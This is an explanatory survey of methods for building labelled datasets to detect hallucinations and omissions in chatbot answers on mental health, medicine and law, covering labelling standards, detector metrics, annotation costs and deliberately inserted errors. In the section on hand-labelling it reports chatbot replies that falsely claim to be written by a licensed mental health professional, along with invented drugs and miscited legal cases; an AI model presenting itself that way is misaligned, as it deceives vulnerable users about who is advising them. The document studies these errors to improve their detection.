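# Building annotated datasets for detecting hallucinations and omissions in domain-specific chatbot answers

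## What hallucinations, omissions and labelled datasets are

Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. A chatbot built on one can state something false, which researchers call a hallucination, or leave out something the user needed to know, which they call an omission. These errors matter most where people act on the answers, as they do in mental health, medicine and law, and much recent work aims to build software that detects them automatically. Testing that software requires a labelled dataset, which is a collection of chatbot answers in which someone has already marked the ones that contain errors.

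### Two kinds of error

A hallucination is a statement in an answer that is false, fabricated or unsupported by the evidence the answer should rest on. An omission is information that an answer should have contained but did not. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with two short exchanges.

In an example of hallucination, a user asks which medication doctors commonly prescribe for anxiety. The chatbot names "Anxiolyze-500" as the most common choice and adds that more than 80% of psychiatrists recommend it first. Both the drug and the statistic are invented. In an example of omission, a user mentions thoughts of self-harm and asks what to do. The chatbot advises talking to someone trustworthy, such as a friend or relative. The reply contains nothing false, but it does not mention a crisis line (988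 in the United States), emergency services or professional help, and it does not try to find out whether the user is in immediate danger.

An annotator, the person who labels the answers, can underline "Anxiolyze-500" and look it up, but to notice the missing crisis line, they need to know what a good answer would have contained. Users face the same problem with less knowledge. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) calls omission a "silent" failure, because a reply can be coherent and kind and still leave out what mattered most. In that study, annotators labelled the answers that Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, gave to 2,075 constructed mental health questions, and found hallucinations in 6.5% of them and omissions in 13.2%.

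Whether missing content counts as an omission depends on what the answer should have included. Ni and colleagues count only clinically substantive or safety-critical content that one could reasonably expect, whether or not the user asked for it. The instructions that Hussain and colleagues wrote for a language model are broader and also cover missing nuances and alternative perspectives. By that standard, almost any short answer omits something. Omissions are easier to check for in a summary of a medical consultation, because the annotator can compare it with the record. For a chatbot's answer to an open-ended question, there is often no such record.

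### Faithful to a document, or true

Defining a hallucination also involves choosing what to check the answer against. Many chatbots answer from documents through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and then gives them to the model with the question. An annotator can check such an answer against the passages, which tests faithfulness, or against facts about the world, which tests factual truth.

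*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks about the rules of a free trial. The retrieved passages list the trial's length as 14 days and contain nothing about email support. The chatbot answers that the trial lasts 14 days and comes with priority email support. If the company does offer trial users that support, but describes it on another page, the claim about support is true but unfaithful to the passages. If the company cut the trial to ten days last week and nobody updated the passages, the claim about 14 days is faithful but false.

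Yu and colleagues choose strict faithfulness because an auditor can then verify every claim by reading the passages alone. That is reasonable where the documents are the authority, as with a company's own policies, but less so in medicine, where documents age quickly. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) compared the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work. The substantive changes were enough for 630 test cases across 140 topics. An answer faithful to the older version could therefore be wrong according to the newer one.

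Some sentences fall between the two tests. For example, a news article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary of it credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The article supports that claim only if the reader knows that the green jacket is awarded for winning the Masters. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) has a separate label for claims that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. On average, about 9% of the sentences in the paper's model-written summaries received this label.

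The choice of standard can affect a study's results more than anything else. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) collected 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer, and had a person label them for factual truth. It also defined the two standards formally. Under faithfulness, an answer counts as a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it counts only if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is specific, checkable and false. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, the capital of France" is a hallucination under faithfulness but not under factual correctness, because the addition is true but absent from the reference. "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination under both standards, because the added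 date is also false.

They then gave the same answers to several LLM judges, which are language models prompted to assess another model's answers. When the prompt defined hallucination as unfaithfulness, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the human annotator had found free of error. When the prompt defined it as factual error, the same model flagged 76 of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, flagging 84 with the first prompt and 54 with the second. These were trivia questions, but for medical questions too, a reported hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which standard the labels follow.

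### What labelled datasets are for

The simplest labelled datasets have one row per answer, containing the question, the answer and a yes or no label for whether the answer has a given error. A row marked yes is a positive example. People use such datasets for three purposes, which have different requirements: measuring how often a chatbot errs, testing detectors (automatic methods that flag answers as containing an error) and training detectors.

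Measuring prevalence, the share of answers that are positive examples, requires a representative sample because prevalence depends on the questions asked. In the study by Ni and colleagues, 36.2% of the answers on crisis and suicidality contained an omission, compared with 3.7% of those on specific comorbidities (other illnesses alongside the main one). The overall rate of 13.2% depends on the mix of topics the researchers planned, so it cannot stand in for the rate at any particular service. Prevalence also depends on the model. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives figures for the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a hand-labelled collection of answers that older models wrote from retrieved passages. The share with a hallucination ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B.

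A dataset for testing detectors doesn't need a realistic error rate, and is often better without one, because a sample with only three errors tests very little. To get more errors, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, kept only questions on which one large model's answer shared hardly any wording with the reference answer. Hallucinations made up 35% of the resulting set, so that figure can't be used to estimate how often models err.

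A test needs correct labels. When Yu and colleagues relabelled the test portion of RAGTruth, they found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original annotators had marked. Under the original labels, a detector that caught the unmarked cases would have lost points for them.

Some detectors need thousands of labelled examples for training. Chen and colleagues argue that these labels may be of mixed quality, since that is what most teams can afford, but that labels for testing need human verification. In their experiments, however, trained detectors did significantly worse when the labelling mistakes depended on the content of the answer, as an LLM judge's mistakes tend to. The test must also exclude answers used for training, because a detector can score well on those by memorising them. The question-answering part of RAGTruth is therefore already split into 4,892 answers for training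 and 875 for testing.

### How to score a detector

LLM judges are among the most common detectors, and Hussain and colleagues used one as a baseline. They gave it the user's question, the chatbot's answer and a definition of each error, and prompted it for two scores from 1 to 10, one for hallucination and one for omission. They then picked a cut-off and flagged answers on the wrong side of it. Other detectors split an answer into single claims and check each against evidence, ask the chatbot the same question several times and check whether its answers disagree, or use signals from inside the model.

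Whatever the method, the scoring rests on four counts. Suppose a detector examines 100 answers, of which 10 contain a hallucination:

| | Hallucination | No hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Prevalence is 10 out of 100, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged answers that contain the error, is 6 out of 15, or 40%. Recall, the share of answers containing the error that the detector flags, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false-alarm rate, the share of error-free answers that it flags, is 9 out of 90, or 10%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 0.48. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging every answer or by flagging only one sure case.

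Accuracy, the share of all answers that the detector classifies correctly, is 87% in this table. A detector that never flagged anything would reach 90%, so accuracy is nearly useless for judging detectors when errors are rare.

Precision and F1 also depend on prevalence. If half of 100 answers contain a hallucination, the same detector, with its recall of 60% and false-alarm rate of 10%, flags 30 answers correctly and 5 wrongly. Precision rises to 86% and F1 to 0.71, though the detector is no better than before. Hussain and colleagues found a hallucination prevalence of about 2% in their mental health dataset. At 2%, 1,000 answers would include 20 hallucinations, and the detector would flag 12 of them along with 98 sound answers. Precision would fall to 11%, and anyone checking the flagged answers by hand would discard about eight for every one they kept.

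### Where the errors should come from

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort hallucination datasets by how the errors got into them. Natural errors are those a model made in ordinary use or under an ordinary prompt. Elicited errors, which they call semi-natural, are also the model's own, but the builders set up conditions that made errors likely, for instance by withholding a document needed to answer the question. Synthetic errors are those a person, or a model under instruction, deliberately inserted into a text. Natural errors are the most similar to those a deployed detector will encounter, but builders have little control over their number or kind. Builders have much more control over synthetic errors, but a detector may learn to recognize traces of the procedure that made them.

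Opinion on how to build a dataset divides roughly along these lines, with a further split over who should do the labelling.

Some argue that people, preferably with domain expertise, should label real chatbot answers by hand. They hold that a detector should be exposed to the errors models actually make, and that informed human judgement is the best available standard for identifying those errors.

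Another view is that builders should create the errors themselves, by altering sound answers or by setting up conditions in which a model tends to fail. Its supporters point out that this produces many examples of errors at low cost and lets builders choose which kinds to include.

The remaining view is that labels should come from language models or existing records, such as clinical guidelines. Its supporters argue that experts have too little time to label at scale, and that checking a sample is a better use of it.

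The dispute is partly about whether a detector that catches artificially created errors also catches real ones, and how much anyone can conclude from a test with a few dozen positive examples. It is also about what annotators should mark in an answer, who decides that something is missing when there is no source to compare with, and whether disagreement between two experts means that one of them is mistaken or that the answer has no single correct label.

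## The case for hand-labelling real chatbot answers

The main argument for hand-labelling real chatbot answers is that shortcuts may miss errors that nobody would think to invent, or that only someone who knows the subject would recognise.

The first comes from Hussain and colleagues. A user asked about transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment for depression, and the chatbot's reply began "As a licensed mental health professional". Another reply, to an anxious user, claimed that its writer had worked with many people who felt the same way. The advice that followed may have been sound, and an LLM judge called the first reply mostly accurate. The dataset counts both as hallucinations because no professional wrote them. Someone asked to invent errors for a test would probably change a dose or make up a drug, and might not think of a false claim about who is answering.

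The second example comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested research tools sold to lawyers. One of them, Lexis+ AI, answered that a new Missouri law makes unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The case exists and discusses that law, but the Missouri Supreme Court's ruling struck the law down. Software that only checks whether a citation is real would pass this answer. To catch the error, a reader has to open the case and distinguish the court's ruling from its summary of the background.

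People make mistakes when they label, but labels from a language model may contain the same mistakes as the detectors being tested, many of which are also language models. A detector would then score well for repeating those mistakes. A hand-labelled sample of ordinary answers, if it is representative, can also be used to estimate how often chatbots make errors, which a set of deliberately created errors cannot.

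Whether a dataset delivers all this depends on which questions its builders used and how they turned several people's opinions into one label.

### Clinicians and patients as annotators

Hussain and colleagues worked with user prompts paired with chatbot replies. Their annotators came from four groups: mental health clinicians, healthcare administrators with expertise in mental health, patients with a diagnosis, and caregivers. The researchers chose this mix because a chatbot in use has to be safe from each group's point of view.

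Three annotators from different groups labelled each pair, and a senior "meta-expert" settled the label unless all three agreed. After further quality filtering, the researchers had 4,418 pairs labelled for hallucination, of which 87 (1.97%) were positive, and 3,368 labelled for omission, of which 124 (3.68%) were positive. They accept the limited scale in exchange for careful labels, and they consider the low rates realistic because harmful replies are rare in deployment.

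The paper omits several facts that a reader would need. The researchers do not name the chatbot or chatbots that wrote the replies, or say whether the prompts came from real users. They do not report how often the three annotators agreed or how many pairs went to the meta-expert. They do not explain what the quality filter removed or why one set has 1,050 more pairs than the other.

We cannot tell what the 2% rate measures without knowing which chatbot was used and where the prompts came from. The same paper uses a second set of 994 mental health conversations from the public data site Kaggle, in which 243 replies (24%) contain a hallucination and 511 (51%) an omission. The hallucination rate in this set is twelve times that in the first, although both concern mental health. The researchers do not explain how the Kaggle replies were labelled either, so the difference could come from the chatbots,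 the questions or the labellers.

It is also unclear exactly who did the labelling. In a study of human performance, the researchers started with 233 people and dropped everyone whose labels had an F1 below 0.2. That left 55: 17 patients, 15 members of the general public, nine licensed providers, nine researchers, four care partners and one administrator. The four groups listed in the description of the labelling don't include members of the public or researchers, so these 55 may not be the same people who produced the dataset.

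The filter removed some people who had scored zero because their batch contained no errors to find. Any project with rare errors will have this problem if it uses such a filter. If 2% of pairs contain a hallucination, a random batch of 50 will contain none about 36% of the time, so a careful annotator can fail by chance.

The labelling rule is also puzzling, because the meta-expert would have had nothing to rule on if every label needed "unanimous consensus". Disputed pairs may have stayed in the dataset with the meta-expert's verdict, in which case an unknown share of the 87 hallucinations rests on one person's judgement. Alternatively, pairs still in dispute may have been dropped. The dataset would then lack the subtle cases on which informed people disagree, making it easier than real use.

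The difference also matters for prevalence. Suppose each of three annotators independently notices 70% of hallucinations. All three will notice the same hallucination only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so requiring all three votes for a positive label would miss about two thirds of the errors. Hussain and colleagues write that the imbalance between positives and negatives reflects reality, but in the same sentence they mention that each pair had to pass unanimous consensus and quality filtering. The more positives those conditions removed, the less reliable the 2% is as a measure of the chatbot's error rate.

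A strict rule makes the positive labels trustworthy, which matters a lot in a test set. But any errors it missed are now among the 4,331 pairs labelled negative, and RAGTruth's original labels have the same problem.

### Questions assembled from four elements

Four of the same researchers also worked on the study by Ni and colleagues, which gives much more detail about where its questions came from. Each question combines the user's background, the clinical topic, the context and the tone.

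For background, the researchers selected up to three facts from nine categories, such as age group, employment and whether the person is a caregiver. They selected the topic from a list of ten. The context was a short description of the person's situation, taken from Reddit and HealingWell forum posts or from scenarios the team wrote. For tone, they selected up to two of twelve labels, such as "hopeless" or "confused". One combination might be a caregiver who feels hopeless and asks about suicidality.

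GPT-4o then wrote each combination up as a single first-person message of at most 300 words. Because random combinations can be absurd, the researchers also used GPT-4o to filter out unrealistic ones, such as a retired user under 18. Experts then checked that the remaining questions were consistent and clinically plausible. Llama 3.3 answered the 2,075 questions. Three annotators independently labelled every answer for both errors, and a senior team of medical informatics experts settled disagreements.

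The overall rates of 6.5% for hallucinations (134 answers) and 13.2% for omissions (273 answers) conceal wide differences between topics:

| Topic | Questions | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication-specific issues | 174 | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| Professional care navigation | 155 | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Anxiety | 300 | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Clinical depression | 348 | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Social and relationship dynamics | 179 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
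| Treatment approaches | 272 | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 4.3% | 36.2% |
| Specific comorbidities | 189 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Identity and self-perception | 184 | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Administrative and legal concerns | 98 | 0.0% | 6.1% |

(The ten topics add up to 2,062 questions, 13 short of the total.)

Hallucinations were most common in answers about medication, while crisis questions led to 59 omissions but only seven hallucinations. A plausible reason is that answers about medication tend to include names, doses and side effects, any of which can be wrong, whereas a reply to someone in crisis needs a few specific things that the chatbot can leave out. A team that chose its questions to catch hallucinations could easily miss the topic with the most dangerous omissions.

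Although the errors in this set are natural, only 29.1% of the questions had a context from a naturalistic source such as a forum. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that the set may not represent how people really describe their troubles. The realism filter also made the questions less natural by removing inconsistent ones, since people in distress do sometimes contradict themselves.

### How the choice of questions sets the error rate

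To find out what makes a question likely to go wrong, Ni and colleagues compared questions that led to an error with similar ones that did not. They tested each of the four elements in turn, using the other three to estimate every question's probability of failure (its propensity score). They then paired each failed question with a successful one that had almost the same score, discarded those without a close match, and checked whether the failed and successful questions differed in the element being tested.

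Context made a significant difference, but user background, topic and tone did not. In 135 matched pairs for omissions, the failed questions averaged 21.6 words, against 12.9 for the questions they were matched with, and were nearly three school grades harder to read. They also contained more ambiguous pronouns and more medical terms. In 76 pairs for hallucinations, the failed questions averaged 21.9 words and the others 17.1.

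The result for topic is hard to reconcile with omission rates ranging from 3.7% to 36.2%. Matching discards many cases (in the round on context, only about half of the omissions were matched), so finding no significant difference among the rest is weak evidence that topic doesn't matter. The paper's abstract names both tone and context as sources of failure, but the evidence for tone comes from a separate predictive model, not the matched pairs.

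Length probably doesn't explain all the failures either. When the researchers looked for near-identical questions with different outcomes, some of the failures were very short, such as "How long does depression last?", and their successful counterparts specified more clearly what the person wanted to know. Only 66 of the 273 omissions had such a counterpart. GPT-4o, which rated these pairs, gave its highest scores for ambiguity.

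The overall error rate depends on the mix of questions, because error rates differ by topic. Crisis questions make up about 8% of this set. If they made up half, as they might at a service for people in distress, and the rates within each topic stayed the same, omissions would rise from 13% to about 24% and hallucinations would fall slightly, from 6.5% to about 5.4%, with no change in the model. The context has a similar effect, so a set of short, tidy questions will tend to understate how often a chatbot leaves out information.

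This weakens one part of the case for hand-labelling. A dataset of real answers is representative of use only if its questions are representative too, and neither mental health study shows that its questions are.

### The annotation procedure of TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues describe their labelling in more detail than the mental health studies do. Their dataset, TRIVIA+, covers mostly general knowledge, with a small part on COVID-19. Three models answered questions from reference texts, and 18 annotators labelled the answers for faithfulness to those texts. The annotators were all fluent in English, and the researchers trained them in two rounds. They were not domain experts in the way a clinician is, so the study is more useful as an example of how to label answers than as evidence about expert judgement.

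The prefilter first selected questions for which the largest model's answer shared few words with the known answer. The cut-off was a score of 0.1 on ROUGE, which measures overlap from 0 to 1. The two smaller models then answered the remaining questions. The filter does not change the answers, so every error is still natural, but annotators find far more errors per hour. Of the final 3,224 answers, 1,123 were unfaithful.

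The prefilter discards answers that overlap heavily with the right answer, so it can miss errors that change only a word or number. If the right answer gives a dose of 15 milligrams and the model writes an otherwise identical sentence with 50, the filter discards a dangerous error. Chen and colleagues recognise this risk and defend the filter by reporting that detectors did about equally well on answers with almost no overlap (below 0.01) and on those with slightly more (0.01 to 0.1). But both groups lie below the cut-off, so the comparison cannot show how detectors would do on the discarded answers. For medical chatbots, where a single wrong word can matter most, such a filter is risky on its own. Adding a random sample of unfiltered answers would at least show what it misses.

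Annotators gave every sentence a label, such as "Supported" or "Contradicted". For the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each answer. Where they disagreed, two more joined, and if fewer than three of the four then agreed, another two were added. This concentrates effort on the hard cases, but it doesn't catch errors when the first two annotators make the same mistake. After training, annotators who agreed with each other were still wrong about 11% of the time.

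For the remaining two thirds, the researchers removed several weak annotators, then collected three votes on every answer. They identified the weak annotators using a model that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 to estimate how often observers err when the right answers are unknown.

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one true label, which is unknown, and that every annotator has a fixed probability of giving each label when the truth is "Supported", other probabilities when it is "Contradicted", and so on. It also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently of one another. The calculation usually starts with the majority vote as a first guess at the true labels and estimates each annotator's probabilities by comparing their labels with that guess. It then uses these estimates to calculate how probable each label is for each item, giving more weight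 to reliable annotators. The two steps are repeated with the improved guess until the estimates barely change.

For a single item, the probability that the true label is *k* is proportional to

*p*(*k*) × *q*₁(*k*) × *q*₂(*k*) × *q*₃(*k*) × …

where *p*(*k*) is the share of all items with label *k*, and *q*₁(*k*) is the probability that the first annotator would vote as they did if *k* were true.

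Suppose that 35% of sentences contain an error. Annotators A and B each flag 80% of the faulty sentences and 10% of the sound ones, while C guesses and flags half of each. On one sentence, A and C flag an error and B does not, so a majority vote labels it faulty. In the model, the probability that a sentence is faulty and receives these votes is 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.028. The probability that it is sound and receives them is 0.65 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.029. The probability of an error given these votes is therefore only 49%. C's vote has no effect on this result because C flags faulty and sound sentences equally often, which leaves only the conflicting votes of A and B.

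Chen and colleagues used the model to decide which annotators to drop, but took the labels from the majority vote. The model's assumption that annotators make mistakes independently may not hold in specialised domains. If most annotators share a gap in their knowledge, someone without that gap will often disagree with them, and the model will rate that person as unreliable. In a mixed panel, for example, the only clinician to notice a missing warning could be rated the least reliable annotator.

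The last step gives the whole answer the strictest label that any of its sentences received. In an example from the paper, the text supports two of the three sentences in an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg but does not mention the casualty figure in the other, so the whole answer counts as unfaithful. This rule is sensible when a single false statement can do harm, but it compounds annotators' mistakes. If they wrongly mark 3% of sound sentences at random, they will wrongly mark about 26% of sound ten-sentence answers. The rule also cannot record an omission, because a missing sentence has no label.

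### A medical guideline and the law as standards

Annotation is easier when answers can be checked against an authoritative reference. In *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, Qin, Shao and colleagues (2026) used the 2022 American heart failure guideline as the reference. They asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Copilot all 108 questions from an earlier study of patient education, once each, which produced 432 answers.

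Two reviewers with training in cardiovascular surgery checked every answer against the guideline and, where it was silent, against other clinical evidence. A senior cardiologist ruled on disagreements that discussion did not settle. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained at least one clinically meaningful statement that conflicted with the guideline, lacked support, applied a finding too broadly or could mislead a patient. The reviewers' agreement before discussion was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. (Kappa measures the agreement between two annotators beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

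The researchers found hallucinations in 40 answers, or 9.3%: six from DeepSeek, eight from ChatGPT, ten from Copilot and 16 from Perplexity. None was highly severe, which they defined as likely to encourage unsafe action, delay emergency care or contradict core treatment. The study is good evidence that specialists with a guideline can label real medical answers consistently, at least for hallucinations.

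It is much less useful for studying omissions, which the reviewers did not label. They considered completeness only as part of a general quality score. The prompt also asked each chatbot for a concise answer, so it would have been hard to tell whether missing information was a failure or what the user had requested.

The legal study by Magesh and colleagues codes incomplete answers separately from hallucinated ones. The researchers wrote or gathered 202 questions and put them to three commercial research tools and to GPT-4. They registered the questions publicly before testing so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They scored every answer by hand on two scales, one for whether it was correct and one for whether its cited sources supported it.

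One of their examples is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The correct answer is yes, as *Obergefell v. Hodges* established. An answer that says yes and cites *Obergefell* is accurate. One that says yes but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is a hallucination because the source does not support the claim. An answer that says yes without citing anything is incomplete, and so is a refusal to answer.

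"Incomplete" in this study therefore means that the tool gave no usable answer or no authority for it. An accurate answer that addresses only part of the question counts as correct, so the incomplete rates of 18%, 25% and 62% for the three commercial tools are not omission rates. The 62% rate is for Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a much smaller collection of documents than the other two and so often found nothing to base an answer on.

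The answer about camping in Missouri did not mention that the court had struck down the law. The researchers coded it as a hallucination because this omission made the answer false. Their scheme does not record omissions that leave the rest of an answer true.

The labels were fairly reproducible. A fourth person, who had only the written instructions, relabelled 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them (a kappa of 0.77). By these labels, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one in six questions, and Westlaw's tool on a third of them. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. As in TRIVIA+, one false statement is enough for an answer to be labelled a hallucination, so longer answers have more chances to get that label.

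### Expert time, privacy and ageing

Hand-labelling is slow mainly because annotators spend most of their time on answers with nothing wrong. A rough measure is the number of times someone had to read an answer for each error that the project found, leaving adjudication aside:

| Study and error | Answers | Readings of each | Errors found | Readings per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and colleagues, hallucinations | 4,418 | 3 | 87 | 152 |
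| Hussain and colleagues, omissions | 3,368 | 3 | 124 | 81 |
| Ni and colleagues, hallucinations | 2,075 | 3 | 134 | 46 |
| Ni and colleagues, omissions | 2,075 | 3 | 273 | 23 |
| Qin and colleagues, hallucinations | 432 | 2 | 40 | 22 |

If one reading takes five minutes, each hallucination in the first row took nearly 13 hours of work. The prefilter and flexible number of votes in TRIVIA+ reduce this to between 8 and 12 readings per hallucination, which explains why builders accept the bias that filtering introduces.

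In law, each reading takes longer. Magesh and colleagues had to paste every question into the commercial tools by hand, then read the cases that the answers cited. They rejected the usual shortcut of having language models check the output, because they considered it unsuitable for work that depends so much on fidelity to authority. They call the process, which covered only 202 questions, expensive and time-consuming.

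Privacy is an obstacle that more money does not remove. The best material for this approach would be conversations between a chatbot and the people who rely on it. In mental health, medicine and law, these conversations are among the most private texts people write. Three annotators and an adjudicator, all strangers to the person, would read them, and deleting names may not be enough when the story identifies the person.

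Researchers mostly avoid the problem by not using such conversations. Qin and colleagues needed no ethical approval because they used standard questions and no patient data. Ni and colleagues assembled their questions, Magesh and colleagues wrote most of theirs, and Hussain and colleagues do not give the source of their prompts. None of these datasets is known to contain exchanges with a chatbot's actual users. Each question in the heart failure study stood alone, so the study did not capture how patients add personal details, ask follow-up questions and change their minds. Hand-labelled data is therefore better evidence of the answers a detector will process in use than of the conversations around them.

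The remaining drawback is that the data ages. Qin and colleagues collected their answers in the first five days of August 2025 and published more than 14 months later, in October 2026. They describe their results as specific to that time. Magesh and colleagues ran their tests between March and May 2024, and the journal version appeared in April 2025. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in an online journal on legal research, advises reading that study with caution because it appears to cover older versions of the products. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) says that legal studies are generally published about a year after the technology they test.

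A new version of a chatbot can immediately make its measured error rates obsolete, but the labelled answers stay useful for longer. If a chatbot claimed to be a licensed professional in an old dataset, that claim is still a hallucination, and a detector should still catch it. However, if newer models make fewer crude errors and more subtle ones, a detector's score on old answers will overstate how well it works on new ones. With hand-labelling, the only way to check is to collect new answers and have people label them. Each answer costs as much to label as before, and if errors have become rarer, each error found costs more.

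## The case for creating errors on purpose

A team that creates its own errors does not have to search for them. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons for doing this: natural hallucinations are infrequent, appear unpredictably, vary from model to model and are expensive to annotate. Inserted errors avoid all four problems because the team knows where each error is, what kind it is and what the correct text was.

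Inserting errors on purpose saves the most work when the errors are both rare and dangerous. Ni and colleagues found seven hallucinations in 163 answers on crisis and suicidality. At that rate, three annotators would each have to read about 4,700 such answers to find 200 hallucinations. Inserting 200 hallucinations requires only 200 sound answers.

Creating errors on purpose also makes omissions easier to label. If someone deletes the sentence about a crisis line from a good answer, they have a record of exactly what is missing, so no annotator has to notice the gap.

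The unaltered original is also useful because it closely matches the altered version in topic, length and style. If a detector flags only the altered version, the error is almost certainly the reason. Builders can also make new examples when models may have seen the old ones in training, and they can avoid the privacy problem of real conversations by starting from public or acted texts.

### Natural, elicited and synthetic errors

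How much a builder gains depends on how much of the error they control, which increases from natural through elicited to synthetic errors.

Only synthetic errors come already labeled. Elicitation produces a higher error rate than ordinary questions do, but the model still makes those errors itself, so someone has to find them.

The boundary between natural and deliberately created errors is not sharp. The PsiloQA paper, which introduced a dataset of elicited hallucinations, listed the errors as "natural" because nobody had inserted them. A year later, two of the same researchers, Belikova and Rykov, classed the dataset as semi-natural. The later term is more informative because it shows that the builders arranged for the models to fail, so the dataset's error rate is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

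### Making a model likely to fail

One simple way to elicit hallucinations is to ask a factual question and withhold the document that answers it. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) used this method in *When Models Lie, We Learn* to build PsiloQA, a dataset of about 70,000 answers in 14 languages. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o random Wikipedia passages and had it write three questions of varying difficulty about each, with correct answers. Then 24 language models answered the questions without seeing the passages. GPT-4o compared each reply with the passage and the correct answer, and marked the words that did not match.

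The researchers discarded 6,575 examples, including refusals to answer, subjective questions and questions that made no sense without the passage. About 14,000 of the remaining answers, or roughly one in five, contained no hallucination. The researchers estimate that the labelling cost $535. They roughly estimate that labelling the question-answering part of RAGTruth by hand cost $3,000, for fewer than a tenth as many answers.

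Labelling is easier here because the labeller has an answer key that the answering models lacked. But the labels still come from a model, GPT-4o. When three human annotators marked 100 of the English answers, their combined marks overlapped 71% with GPT-4o's, compared with an average of 77% between pairs of annotators. Withholding the document also produces only one kind of failure, in which a model answers from memory and gets it wrong. PsiloQA has no cases in which a model finds the right passage but misreads it, as a legal or medical chatbot might.

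Builders can also pick questions on which models tend to fail. For *HaluEval-Wild*, Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) searched about 100,000 real conversations between users and ChatGPT for replies with phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" or "As an AI language model", which they took as a sign of a hard question. They trained a classifier on 4,270 of these questions and 4,270 others, then used it to pick 8,067 candidates from the full set. GPT-4 sorted the candidates into five types, such as requests for complex reasoning and questions that contain a mistake, and people checked the sorting. The researchers then put the questions to Alpaca, a weak early model, and kept only those on which it hallucinated, until they had 100 of each type.

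The 500 questions are real, but users do not ask them in these proportions, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the set may not reflect everyday use. The selection also depends on whether ChatGPT apologised or hedged, so the set probably misses many questions that ChatGPT answered confidently and wrongly, which may be the most important ones in medicine.

Elicitation also produces fewer errors as models improve. With GPT-4 as the judge, Alpaca hallucinated on 99% of the 500 questions and GPT-4 Turbo on 19%. Dataset builders have to keep finding harder questions to get errors from strong models.

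In specialised domains, experts can write questions meant to cause errors. For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) first had 100 mental health professionals evaluate answers to real questions from a counselling forum. They then picked six failures from the professionals' comments: recommending a specific medication, suggesting a particular therapy technique, speculating about symptoms, being judgmental, being apathetic and making unsupported assumptions. Ten of the professionals each wrote two realistic questions for every failure that might lead a chatbot to commit it, giving 120 questions in all. Nine models answered every question, and five other practitioners checked the 1,080 answers for the failure each question was meant to cause.

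The questions about therapy techniques produced the intended failure in 85% of GPT-5's answers, but those about medication produced none in five of the nine models, including GPT-4, whose earlier answers had given the researchers the idea of testing for medication advice. Averaged over all models and types of failure, about a quarter of the answers contained the intended failure. That is a high yield for this kind of work, but labelling each answer with the failure its question was meant to cause would have been wrong about three times in four.

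CounselBench is more useful as an example of how to elicit errors than as a source of them, because apathy and a judgmental tone are neither hallucinations nor omissions. Clinicians could use the same procedure to target omissions by writing questions whose safe answer depends on something chatbots tend to leave out.

### Writing errors into sound text

Inserting an error directly should remove doubt about whether an answer contains it. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tried this on a large scale with ChatGPT. They gave it a question, the right answer and some background text, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The prompt described four ways to go wrong, such as contradicting the background text or misunderstanding the question, with examples. In one example, the question is which US highway leads to a certain road in Kentucky,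 the right answer is US 60, and the sample wrong answer is US 70.

The researchers prompted ChatGPT in two different ways to get two wrong answers. They then asked it to pick the correct one, without mentioning that both were wrong, so that it would choose the more convincing answer. This produced 30,000 hallucinated texts, divided equally among answers to questions, replies in a dialogue and news summaries.

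The same team also had three people label each of 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT answers. The labelers found hallucinations in 977, even though the team had chosen questions on which ChatGPT's answers varied most. Finding those positive examples took 15,000 readings, while the 30,000 synthetic ones needed no annotators.

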